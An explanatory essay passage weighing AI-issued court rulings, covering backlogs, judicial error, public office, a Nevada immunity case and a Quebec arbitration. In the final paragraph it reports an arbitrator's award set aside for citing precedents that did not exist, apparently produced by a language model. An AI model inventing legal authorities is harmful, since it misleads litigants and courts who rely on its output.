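One argument for wider use is that it could help people who wait years for a ruling or can't afford to seek one. The Crown Court in England and Wales had more than 60,000 cases outstanding at the end of 2022, and the backlog has grown since. A tenant without a lawyer might reasonably prefer a cheap AI ruling next week, with a right of appeal to a judge, over waiting two years for a hearing. AI could also catch judges' mistakes. In the car accident experiment, 14 judges got the relevant date wrong, an error GPT-5 never made. Quebec's guidelines apparently allow judges to use AI to improve a ruling's prose but not to check whether the ruling is mistaken.

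Opponents reply that a text can read like a judgment without anyone having judged the case. They think a judge has to assess witnesses in person, understand the social situation behind the dispute, and give the reasons that actually led to the decision. A model that reaches the same result by imitating the form of legal opinions hasn't done this, even if experts can't tell its text from a judge's.

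This sets a standard that human judges don't always meet. The judges in the war crimes experiment, for example, never mentioned the sympathy that seems to have influenced them. Any argument based on what models cannot do also has to be revised as models improve. A text-based system has difficulty assessing a nervous witness, but that hardly matters in an appeal conducted entirely on paper.

The argument from public office is more durable because it would apply even to a flawless model. A judge has power over the baker because a legal procedure gave it to her, and the state can discipline or remove her through other procedures. Canadian judicial guidelines accordingly bar judges from ever delegating their power to decide, as the Comité d'action's *Répertoire d'initiatives IA dans les tribunaux* (2026) notes. Supporters of AI rulings can answer that a legislature could authorise a system and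 let people appeal to a judge. That would give the system legal authority, but nobody could question it in a confirmation hearing or hold it personally responsible for a cruel decision.

Judges' personal responsibility is less clear than this argument suggests. In a Nevada case, *Phillips v. Parlade*, a litigant tried to sue a state judge for allegedly leaving a ruling entirely to AI. He argued that judicial immunity, which protects judges from civil claims over their decisions, should not cover a ruling that no judge had made. Federal judge Gloria Navarro disagreed because issuing a decision in a pending case is a normal judicial function. According to Tom's Hardware's *Judge allegedly outsourced entire ruling to AI and still can't be sued*, she did not determine whether the state judge had used AI or whether the law would have allowed it. Such litigants can still appeal or complain to a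 disciplinary body, but both are difficult without evidence of what the judge did.

In April 2026, the Quebec Superior Court set aside an arbitrator's award that had dismissed a care provider's claim because of procedural time limits and cited precedents that did not exist. The case raised the question of how anyone detects reliance on AI, which in this instance was revealed by the false citations. The Tribune's *AI’s use in legal decisions poses major risks* reports that the court held the arbitrator could not delegate his decision to anyone, least of all a language model. Blake (2026), in *Don’t use artificial intelligence in reasons for decision*, adds that the court considered AI's rigid logic unsuited to the exercise of discretion. That concern is consistent with Katz and Zamir's findings about models and deadlines.
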